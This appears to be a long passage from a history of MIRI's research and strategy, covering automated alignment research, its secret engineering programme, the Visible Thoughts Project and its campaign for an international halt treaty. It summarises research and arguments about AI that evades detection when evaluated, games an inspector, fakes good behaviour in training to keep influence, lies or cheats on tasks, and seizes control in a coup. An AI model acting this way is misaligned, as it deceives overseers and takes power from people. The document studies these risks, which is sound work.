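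The most detailed test so far appeared in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known failures to fix, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's safety training. The agents had to invent training methods and data that improved a model's results on several public safety tests at once without making it much less capable. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents succeeded on all ten. The best methods also worked on tests the researchers had held back, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

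For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If the model had originally passed 60% of the tests, it would pass 94% after the agents' work and 68% after the researchers' work. The agents tested and revised their methods repeatedly, so some of their advantage may come from the number of attempts. The results on the held-back tests are good evidence that the agents did more than exploit the details of the public tests.

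Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks already existed for them. An agent can improve a score quickly when it can measure each attempt, but nobody has a reliable measure for the hardest alignment problems. Christiano's main worry in 2026 is that training against bad behaviour produces models that work harder to avoid being caught. Such a model would do well on both the public and held-back tests, because current systems can already detect when they are being evaluated.

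People would have to judge the agents' ideas on problems without a benchmark, and there is little evidence on how good those ideas are. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that newer models score worse than older ones on Anthropic's test of taste in safety research once a shortcut is removed, though he notes that the models may simply disagree with the test's designers about what good research is. Summarising his interview with Christiano in *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) says the current hope is that AIs will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. Christiano expects that their conceptual work may still be "slop" at that point, optimised to look good in the short term, and that people will have only months or a few years to decide which of it to trust.

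## MIRI's undisclosed engineering programme

From 2017 to 2020, MIRI's largest research effort was a search for a replacement for the method used to train neural networks, while OpenAI and DeepMind looked for safer ways to train them. MIRI kept the technical details private, and in December 2020 its leaders announced that the work had largely failed.

### Shorter timelines

In April 2017 MIRI announced that its senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was likely to arrive sooner than they had expected. It gave four reasons:

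- AI research had become more exciting and better funded, so more talented people would probably take it up.
- DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory had made AGI their stated goal, and more researchers were willing to think about it.
- The groups working towards it showed clearer signs of making money.
- AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had overtaken the best human players without any new conceptual breakthrough.

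AlphaGo was the only technical evidence on the list. MIRI was impressed that existing techniques had met so few obstacles in going from weak professional play to beating the champions. This lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs AI still needed to rival humans in other fields. Money and attention can speed up research, but they are poor evidence of how much research remains.

MIRI published no exact probabilities, and its researchers disagreed with one another. Their combined estimate still gave a "medium-to-high probability" to scenarios in which nobody had built AGI by 2035, but on average they thought it moderately more likely to arrive before then than they had a year or two earlier. That autumn, MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted Yudkowsky's argument that people who waited for a clear sign would act too late, because even after the next breakthrough nobody would know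 how many more breakthroughs AI needed.

Soares also forecast how much progress MIRI's public research would make in 2017. He scored each area from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress):

| Area | 2015 result | 2016 result | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trust in successors | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerance of errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
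| Specifying values | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The low forecasts partly reflect how few hours MIRI planned to spend on some of these areas. But MIRI had done worst at error tolerance and value specification, the two areas that covered most of its machine-learning agenda. Soares had predicted a 3 for error tolerance in both earlier years. MIRI now planned to spend the year exploring new directions, and it began hiring software engineers.

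### What MIRI disclosed

*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), which Soares wrote with other MIRI staff, gave the fullest public description of the new work. It presented the work as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Gradient descent measures the error in the network's output, adjusts each number inside the network to reduce that error slightly, and repeats this many times. Engineers choose the measure of error but do not design the reasoning that the network develops.

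Soares compared this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who use birth control. Training might likewise produce an AI whose goals differed from the ones its designers had trained it towards. He named three themes for MIRI's alternative:

- "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", as widely applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start to be easy to understand and align;
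- parts of thinking that people could recognise and follow as thinking, without a return to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI;
- experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a computer environment.

The ideas came from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier. MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language suited to mathematical reasoning about what a program does. It aimed to align an AI for limited tasks, as its plan for a pivotal act required. Among other questions, MIRI wanted to know whether there is a reliable way to limit how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. Soares did not expect the new algorithms to compete with existing ones on speed, or to classify pictures of cats soon.

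He called the purpose "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He had been confused about infinity at ten but not at twenty, because by then he had learned the better concepts that mathematicians had worked out. He wanted similarly clear concepts for words such as "optimisation". The agent foundations work had the same purpose, and he warned that anyone who was not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new research either.

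The main practical difference was that MIRI now believed good engineers could also speed up its research. Previously, it had known how to do so only with an unusual kind of mathematician. It wanted programmers as capable as Google's best, but did not require a doctorate or machine learning experience. MIRI recruited Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. At the end of 2017 it set out to hire about ten research staff in two years, and it hired eight.

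This programme fits awkwardly with MIRI's reasoning about timelines. In 2017 MIRI had concluded that if AGI came soon, it would probably share features with existing machine learning, which seems to be a reason to study existing systems. Soares answered that an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align, even after great progress in making current systems more robust. If he was right, MIRI had to find another foundation for AGI and persuade developers to use it, in less time than it had previously expected to have.

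Outsiders knew little beyond this and could not tell whether MIRI had a working optimiser or what its experiments had found. Soares wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", so readers had to take the claim on trust.

### Private by default

In 2017 MIRI kept its exploratory work private as a temporary measure. By November 2018 it had made privacy the default for most of its research. Results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

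One reason for the secrecy was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares thought it very hard to predict whether a new idea would have this effect, and he illustrated the difficulty with two examples from mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a program calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. The square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1, for example, lies between 1.97 and 2.03. This method keeps track of errors but does not make any calculation faster, so publishing a discovery like it would be harmless. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine-learning methods that can.

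He admitted that this concern, one of MIRI's reasons for secrecy, matters less if timelines are short, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone's systems. Belief in short timelines was also why MIRI was hurrying. Soares replied that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

His other reasons were about productivity. Researchers had told him they avoided whole areas of thought because they had not yet worked out whether ideas there might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew their ideas would stay private. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders also took time, and few outsiders seemed to benefit. A commenter on *On MIRI's new research directions* found the policy sensible because it helps people concentrate.

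Soares expected nondisclosure to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less scientific feedback, find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and be unable to help others working on the same problems. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. MIRI released nothing from the new programme comparable to the papers reviewed in 2016.

MIRI lost less in donations than he might have feared. It raised about $2.5 million from 358 donors at the end of 2017, before it announced the full policy (MIRI 2017). Its spending rose from a planned $2.25 million in 2017 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, when Open Philanthropy alone gave $4.38 million. Donors to the private programme relied on their trust in MIRI's staff and on its earlier work.

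Some critics inferred a hidden motive for the secrecy. One argued that it was so poorly suited to its stated purpose that it must have another, such as controlling staff by isolating them from one another. This inference is weak, because organisations often adopt poor policies for the reasons they give.

### Taylor's account and the replies

Jessica Taylor, who had led MIRI's machine-learning agenda, left in 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalled that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect advanced AI sooner. Researchers were told not to ask what their colleagues were working on, because a colleague might have to reveal that a project was secret. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

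Taylor doubted that human-level AI was close. She wrote that people tried hard to change her mind, and to convince her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI even in the abstract. They also discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, saying that serious discussion of the question would bring AI closer.

A former colleague, who had worked at MIRI for almost exactly the same period, replied under a pseudonym:

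| Taylor's claim | The colleague's reply |
|---|---|
| MIRI's leaders moved to shorter timelines and repeatedly tried to persuade others | True, but they sincerely believed it, and a team that shares the concern has better chances |
| MIRI became secretive | True to some extent |
| Researchers were not to ask about each other's work | Does not recall any ban on knowing in broad terms what others were doing, but may have forgotten |
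| The secrecy followed from shorter timelines | The greater worry was a race between DeepMind and OpenAI |

Soares wrote that this reply more or less matched his own memory. He believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but thought she had misunderstood several conversations. For instance, she wrote that he had said "we must" carry out a plan involving nanotechnology. He said he had offered it as his best concrete idea at the time and had meant humanity, not MIRI in particular. Taylor thanked him and added a link to his reply.

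All three agree that the leaders' timelines shortened, that they tried to persuade other staff and that some research became secret. They disagree about how strict the rules were and what the leaders intended. The colleague remembers a sharp change in the leaders' views, while MIRI's announcement mentioned only a moderate one. Both may be accurate, because the announcement gave an average for all research staff.

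Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017. She thinks people around her contributed to it by encouraging her to believe that something as simple as a blog post might destroy the world. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, put more blame on a group of MIRI's critics that she belonged to. She answered him in *Occupational Infohazards*, but their posts can't establish what caused the episode.

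Taylor's account complicates one of Soares's arguments for secrecy. He reported that privacy freed researchers from worrying about where their ideas might lead, while Taylor came to fear her own thoughts. Both accounts rely on self-reports. The policy may have helped those inside a secret project while harming those left out. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, said in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that some research should be highly secret, but that his time at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on such work.

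### The 2020 announcement

In December 2019 MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly for the time they thought was left.

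Other researchers would have reason to try again if MIRI had carried out a sound idea badly, but not if the theory was wrong. Outsiders could not investigate which explanation was right without seeing the theory or the code. By keeping the details private, MIRI also gave up most of the benefit Yudkowsky had seen in failed solutions, since other researchers could not learn from this one.

Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments. A staff member explained that MIRI was scaling back only the directions begun in 2017, after at least one reader took the announcement to mean that it was also abandoning its older mathematical research. The public work of 2020 included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which do not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory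 of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered.

MIRI had no replacement ready. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), it promised only to search for "new angles of attack". It considered hosting a range of approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or keeping parts of the failed programme. It remained pessimistic about most proposals that other organisations were pursuing.

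### The Visible Thoughts Project

One result of the search was a plan to train language models to write down their thoughts. MIRI (2021) offered $1.2 million in prizes for a data set of text adventures, games in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Writers were to add what the dungeon master was thinking at each step.

In MIRI's example, a student at an academy of magic hears a shout and asks his roommate what it was. The thoughts record that another student, a fire mage, has found a zombie and will attack it with fire, and that the roommate recognises the voice but knows nothing about the zombie. So the roommate says he hopes the mage isn't about to set the academy on fire.

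MIRI planned to train a language model in two modes. In one, the model would read the story so far and write the next thoughts. In the other, it would read the story and the thoughts and write the next piece of text. An observer could read the thoughts to predict the story, or edit them to change it. If someone changed the example so that the roommate had seen the zombie, he should say something different.

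Editing the thoughts is a useful test because it shows whether they affect the story or merely accompany it. It would not show how the model produces them, which MIRI deliberately left open. Soares had little hope for alignment plans that relied on an AI having readable thoughts. He and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about whether modern systems could work this way at all.

For the data set, MIRI wanted runs of about 1,000 steps. Each run would contain some 300,000 words and take a skilled author about two months, so a hundred runs would total 30 million words and take one author roughly 20 years. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million for a further hundred. It had tried to do the work privately in mid-2021, in case the method made models more capable, but opened it to outsiders because progress was too slow and it judged the likely gain in capability to be modest.

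MIRI also hoped the prize would attract someone who could run a project with little supervision from Soares and Yudkowsky, because it saw its shortage of such people as its main practical limit. It accepted a first partial run, 266 steps long, in January 2022. It halved the standard payment to $10 a step in March 2023 and stopped recruiting writers that October.

MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the end of the project. MIRI had not obtained the data set it wanted or found someone to lead such work, and it noted that data useful in 2022 might no longer be useful more than two years later. By then, other researchers had found that large language models would write out intermediate reasoning when asked, without 20 years of specially written examples.

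## MIRI's turn from alignment research to halting AI development

After its undisclosed engineering programme failed, MIRI cut back its alignment research. In 2023 it began working towards an international agreement to stop AI development before anyone builds a superintelligence, and announced the change in a January 2024 strategy update. Later that year MIRI (2024) explained that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

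### The argument

MIRI's reasoning has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how to align an AI far more capable than people, and the field is not close to finding out.
2. The first serious failure with such an AI would be final.
3. AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to align it.
4. Governments might agree to stop, and in 2023 this began to look less unlikely.

MIRI concluded that it could do more good by trying to bring about a halt than by continuing to concentrate on research.

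The technical premises come largely from *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 points about why people are unlikely to survive the arrival of powerful AI. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought the field was not on course to build even that. He still thought alignment was possible, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

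To support the first premise, he considered the two kinds of AI MIRI had hoped to build. A sovereign running CEV would need to learn something too complicated to teach on the first attempt. A correctable AI would need a disposition that conflicts with the reasoning that makes it capable, and MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for that disposition. He compared this to training a system that is good at arithmetic to answer 555 when someone asks for 222 + 222. The system might give that answer in training, but it would probably fail to apply the exception to new problems.

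The second premise limits what people can learn by experiment. They can study weak systems safely, but they cannot train an AI by letting it try to kill everyone and then correcting it, so its good behaviour has to carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones. Some failures may not appear in weaker systems, because an AI has no real opportunity to overthrow its makers until it is strong enough to succeed. A reader of the list replied that many alignment researchers expect gradual progress with plenty of smaller failures. Those failures would give people useful practice only if they resembled the fatal one closely enough for the same remedy to work.

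The third premise is partly about dates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The premise also applies within a single system. Suppose an AI that runs a warehouse has learned to satisfy the stock inspector instead of keeping the stock in order. If it also has a false belief about the height of the shelves, it will drop boxes. Training will correct that belief but not the goal, because keeping the stock in order also satisfies the inspector. In a new warehouse, the AI will still be good at moving boxes, but it may find an easier way to satisfy the inspector. Yudkowsky concluded that "capabilities generalize further than alignment" once an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training.

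*AGI Ruin* had argued that the world could not simply decide not to build such an AI. The necessary chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving, so an agreement among the leading developers would only delay the danger unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. Nine months later, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. According to Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week. That December, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was one of sixteen people at a US Senate forum on AI risk. Senator Chuck Schumer opened it by asking them how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

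This is good evidence that politicians had started to listen, but weak evidence about whether they would act. MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but chose it because every other plan it knew of looked worse. The argument therefore depends on great pessimism about research more than on optimism about governments.

### The institute's view in 2001

In 2001 the institute had opposed this kind of policy. The contents page of *Creating Friendly AI* marks "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" with minus signs and "Selective Support" with a plus. Yudkowsky expected any rules Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable", in a passage that Hibbard quoted and criticised. He also thought the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, and that those researchers were the most likely to get Friendliness right.

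Yudkowsky believed that slowing down would increase the danger. In a spring 2001 message, he criticised Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had called for giving up the most dangerous new technologies. He accused Joy of treating 20% and 60% risks to humanity's existence as equally disastrous. Someone who thinks this way may reject a course with a 20% risk and end up with a riskier one, for instance because rogue groups continue the work in secret.

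In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a good outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said that no supporter of regulation he had met had been able to do this. Hibbard answered that he favoured regulation because unregulated AI would probably be unsafe, and that he did not claim to know exactly how to regulate it. The institute's doubts about regulation lasted for years. An overview of its work from some time after 2008 still argued that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it.

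The largest change since then is in what Yudkowsky expects to happen without a ban. In 2001, a delay would have held back a machine that he thought his institute could make safe. Building AI makes sense if it carries a 20% risk and delay carries a 60% risk. But if building it soon is almost certain to kill everyone, whoever does it, then even a ban that often fails is better than none, and stopping the careful projects along with the careless ones loses little.

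The technology has also changed. In 2001 Yudkowsky pictured a small team writing a seed AI, and it is hard to see how inspectors could have found such a project. The leading systems of the 2020s need thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. MIRI's opinion of governments has also improved, but much less, and it still expects them to fail.

### How a halt would work

In 2024 Stewart announced that MIRI was setting up a technical governance team. The team began with two people, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and planned to begin by studying the weaknesses of existing proposals, such as the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves.

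The team published a research agenda in May 2025. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, listed about 400 questions, including how governments could monitor the chips they know about and how they should respond to an AI emergency. They distinguished a halt from an "off switch", by which they meant the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments could build the off switch before deciding whether to use it, so people who disagree with MIRI about the danger could still support it. Barnett and Scher compared the halt with three alternatives:

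| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to build superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

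These ratings are the team's own judgements. Barnett and Scher also called the halt "not a complete strategy", because it leaves open how development should resume.

In November 2025 the team produced a draft treaty that answers Yudkowsky's old challenge in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The team estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore have to include or restrain everyone.

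The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train an AI:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |

The upper limit is strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use existing models.

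To enforce the limits, members would find existing chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only about two weeks to reach 10²². The rule on chips would therefore enforce the upper limit much better than the lower one.

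Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, although they think restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years, the same ability would take 1/27 as much computation, and the 16 chips could do in under two months what had taken them four years. Eventually an ordinary computer would be enough. The treaty's ban on research, together with its limits on chips, is meant to meet the condition in *AGI Ruin* that hardware and software progress both stop.

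Research is harder to inspect than chips, so the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. It also relies on there being few people with the right skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had broken the ban.

Countries that refused to join would face export controls and then sanctions. If these failed, members could take other steps to disrupt a dangerous project. Barnett and Scher's "low" rating for the risk of war therefore depends on these countries giving in before members use force.

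Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would also give up its lead in AI, that inspections could expose secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They think an unrestricted race is more likely than the agreement to end in tyranny, because a handful of people might control the first superintelligence. They also admit that a country that still had its chips could break the agreement quickly, and that the agreement would fail if someone found a way to build powerful AI with little computation.

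The halt might last for decades. The conditions they suggest for ending it include a record of solved alignment problems over several years and broad agreement that the methods work. They reject a short pause in which AI systems would do the alignment research, as OpenAI and Anthropic have hoped, because the first systems capable of helping might be too weak to solve the problem or might be misaligned.

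### The book and the public campaign

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any superintelligence built with methods and knowledge "remotely like" today's would have goals that nobody chose, and would kill everyone in pursuing them. The case for the treaty requires a much weaker assumption, since Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

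The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI reports that several members of Congress said it had affected their thinking, but MIRI also said it was too early to judge the effect with confidence. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons at the end of 2025, and Aaron Scher spoke to a scientific board that advises the UN secretary-general.

Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They therefore described a series of smaller steps, beginning with transparency and measures to build trust. For 2026, MIRI planned to turn the general proposals into specific legislation for politicians to introduce. It also planned to spend less time producing new material and more time helping others explain the danger to their own audiences. In 2026, Soares was still calling for governments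 to halt the training of general-purpose AI.

### The agent foundations team leaves

In mid-2024 MIRI parted ways with the researchers who had continued its mathematical programme. Its leaders considered giving the team a different focus or letting it become an independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial structure, but decided on a complete separation.

Some outsiders thought the separation would benefit both sides. MIRI could take controversial political positions without affecting the researchers' reputation, and the researchers could raise money from people who disagreed with MIRI's politics. One supporter drafted an open letter against the decision but changed his mind after talking to the team. He thought the researchers would be better off with their own budget and agenda than in an organisation that had little hope for their work.

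The new institution did not form as he had hoped. A group called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former members but received fairly little, and researchers still expected to have to apply for grants individually.

### Objections to the change

After the closure, one reader asked what a halt was for, if not to give people time for research like this. Another argued that MIRI should maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment. By this measure, a one-year halt is worth little if nobody is working on alignment. But if campaigning extended the halt from one year to twenty and halved the rate of research, total progress during the halt would still increase tenfold, and the field would have two decades in which to recover. MIRI's choice therefore makes sense if it can get the long halt it wants, but looks much worse if a short one is more likely.

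A member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research and might support more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope for agent foundations. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should first use the time provided by a halt to make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the people who result. This is close to what Wei Dai had recommended instead of MIRI's original plan. Critics answered that running minds on computers is probably decades away, and that if MIRI is relying on it, research on it should start now too. Even much more intelligent people would presumably benefit from earlier work on alignment.

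MIRI may also have generalised too much from its own failures. Its mathematics and its engineering programme were unusual, so their disappointing results are weak evidence about methods that other people use. The arguments about training and the first critical failure do not depend on those results. However, Yudkowsky's claim that the wider field is making no real progress depends heavily on his own judgement, because he also says that the field cannot recognise progress. Scher and colleagues offer evidence that anyone can check, for example that users can easily get round the safeguards on current models and that the models tend to lie or cheat on tasks. This shows that existing methods are unreliable, but not how long it would take to find better ones.

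Other critics doubted that a research institute would be good at politics. MIRI had recruited people for their technical ability, and one reader who welcomed the new strategy wondered whether they could carry it out. A staff member dissented in the strategy update itself, arguing that MIRI was still better at research and should produce technical work to support safety standards. MIRI responded by hiring, and by the end of 2025 it had about seven people in communications. Its governance team does much of the technical policy work that the dissenter wanted. The book's sales suggest that MIRI can reach the public, but getting a treaty signed requires different skills.

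A more pessimistic critic expected governments to act only after a frightening accident, when they might not need MIRI to persuade them. They would still need to know what to do, however, and Scher and colleagues wrote their draft partly to have a workable plan ready.

At the end of 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million, with a further goal of $10 million. One critic objected that this money might otherwise go to the world's poorest people, to farm animals or to other organisations working on AI safety. Another asked for a list of past projects with their costs and results. A MIRI employee replied that it tries unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, and that donors who want a clearly defined product should give MIRI less. He counted the agent foundations research and the book as successes. He also considered a research push in 2020 and 2021 the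 right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.

If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, the $8 million that MIRI expected to spend in 2026 could save 1,600 people. About 8 billion people are alive, so MIRI would do as much good by lowering the probability of extinction by one in five million. That is a small reduction, but the calculation assumes that MIRI's campaign lowers the risk at all. The campaign could instead raise the risk by discouraging people from technical research, as one reader feared, or by leading to a war over enforcement. Other AI safety organisations can make the same calculation, so it gives donors no reason to choose MIRI over them.

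## Whether the early assumptions held up

The early agendas rested on assumptions about when advanced AI would arrive, who would build it, how it would work and how it would go wrong. By 2026 there was enough evidence to test several of them.

### Forecasts

Yudkowsky has published predictions about technology since his teens. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) collected several that he thought dramatic and overconfident. Yudkowsky had recently written that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than they would give one from any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

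| Date | Prediction or claim | Garfinkel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 at the latest, and people will almost certainly misuse it | Wrong |
| 2001 | The institute's own AI will surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power will build an AI that rapidly improves itself | Very likely wrong |
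| Early 2010s | The existing arguments justify a probability of catastrophe of around 50% | Overconfident, because the arguments had large gaps |
| 2016 | Theorems about consistent preferences are a strong reason to fear advanced AI | Overconfident |

He also complained that Yudkowsky had written at length about his early mistakes over the goals of AI but had not publicly learned from these forecasting mistakes.

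Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would give a better impression. He did not count the other predictions, and five bad ones would be a poor record out of ten but a good one out of a hundred. He later accepted that he should have explained how he chose the examples.

Several readers objected that the first two predictions date from when Yudkowsky was about 20, and that he has disowned everything he wrote in those years. The 2001 forecast was also presented as a guess that depended on funding. Another reader replied that a failed prediction stays on someone's record even if they later disown it. Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology case was still relevant because, as with his present claim, Yudkowsky had expected a new technology to kill everyone soon and had spent years working to prevent it.

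Yudkowsky was 29 at the time of the 2008 debate, so the defence that he was young does not apply to it. The debate is also the most important case for judging the early agendas, because the institute planned to build the first superintelligence itself, which would work only if a small team could win.

Other critics of the review thought it measured the wrong thing. One argued that people who have made no large mistakes have mostly made no large claims, and that Yudkowsky had identified an important problem before almost anyone else. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but denied that this made his probabilities reliable. The exact probability can matter a great deal. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic changes humanity's long-term future in only one case in 10,000, compared with one in two if the chance is 50%.

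In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) suggested a test that avoids the problem of selection. If the previous twenty years had supported Yudkowsky's way of thinking, he should be able to predict new events better than people who did not share it. Christiano offered to make competing predictions on any questions Yudkowsky chose.

### The route to advanced AI

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a few programmers to combine published research with some deep insights of their own and write an AI that could reprogram itself, a scenario he summed up as "a brain in a box in a basement". He had two main reasons for thinking the right design mattered more than large resources. First, the human genome is less than a gigabyte, so the instructions for building a brain cannot be very long. Second, chimpanzees have brains much like ours but cannot do science, which suggests that a small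 improvement in design makes an enormous difference.

Garfinkel points out that a short program may still need a vast amount of computation, so the first argument gives little indication of how large a computer a team would need. Developers have made progress mostly by training large networks on huge amounts of data. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep 16 chips unmonitored, and those chips would take about 16 years to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. Hanson came closer in 2008 because he put more weight on computing power and on what a system knows. But he also praised Cyc, a project to enter human knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel considers a dead end.

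Some of the early results depend on the old picture of AI more than others do:

| Early result | What it assumes | Does it apply to a large trained network? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | A system that pursues goals | Yes, as far as the network pursues goals |
| Utility indifference | Designers who can edit the AI's utility function | Not directly, because nobody has written one down |
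| The obstacle from Löb's theorem | An agent that acts only on proofs | No |
| Cooperation between programs that read each other's code | Programs simple enough to analyse | Probably not soon |

Christiano's 2022 article, written partly in reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. It helps to identify which results held up, because Christiano worked on trained networks and shared much of Yudkowsky's concern.

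Most of the agreements about the AI itself concern its goals and incentives. Christiano thought that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from people, possibly in a sudden coup. He also thought that engineers probably could not physically build any reward into training that would be safe for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximise. Yudkowsky had objected to Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human happiness on similar grounds. Christiano also accepted Bostrom's argument that an AI with almost any motive might behave well in training to keep its influence. None of these points depends on a programmer writing the AI's goals by hand.

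Many of his disagreements concern how people would get from existing AI to dangerous AI. He expected AI systems to be too messy for anyone, including another AI, to predict by reading their code, so they would have to judge one another by behaviour, as people do. He also thought developers could keep training a system as it improved, so they would not have to trust a much more intelligent system based on training done at a low level of intelligence.

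MIRI's comparison of training with natural selection is also weaker under this picture. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better analogy, because engineers can choose what to select for and adjust it as they go. He thought breeders who selected people for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely get both, at least within the present range of human behaviour. He expected the method to break down at some point far beyond human abilities. Another researcher who agreed with most of his list was unsure what would happen in this case.

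The 2016 argument about consistent preferences is harder to assess. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. The theorem applies to neural networks as well as to hand-written programs, but by itself it predicts very little, because any series of actions maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly that series and 0 to everything else. Defenders reply that the argument was about competition, in which an agent that wastes resources will lose to one that does not. That prediction is reasonable, but supporting it requires evidence about the competition as well as a theorem.

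Christiano also thought Yudkowsky inferred too much from MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility, since only a handful of people had worked on it, with little effort compared with established research fields. He agreed that people have to succeed the first time it really matters, but thought they could learn from earlier failures.

### Learning human values

Yudkowsky had argued that human values are too complex for any short list of principles to capture. Language models usually do what people mean, though nobody gave them such a list. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make MIRI more hopeful about alignment.

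His argument depends on separating three achievements:

1. An AI understands what people value.
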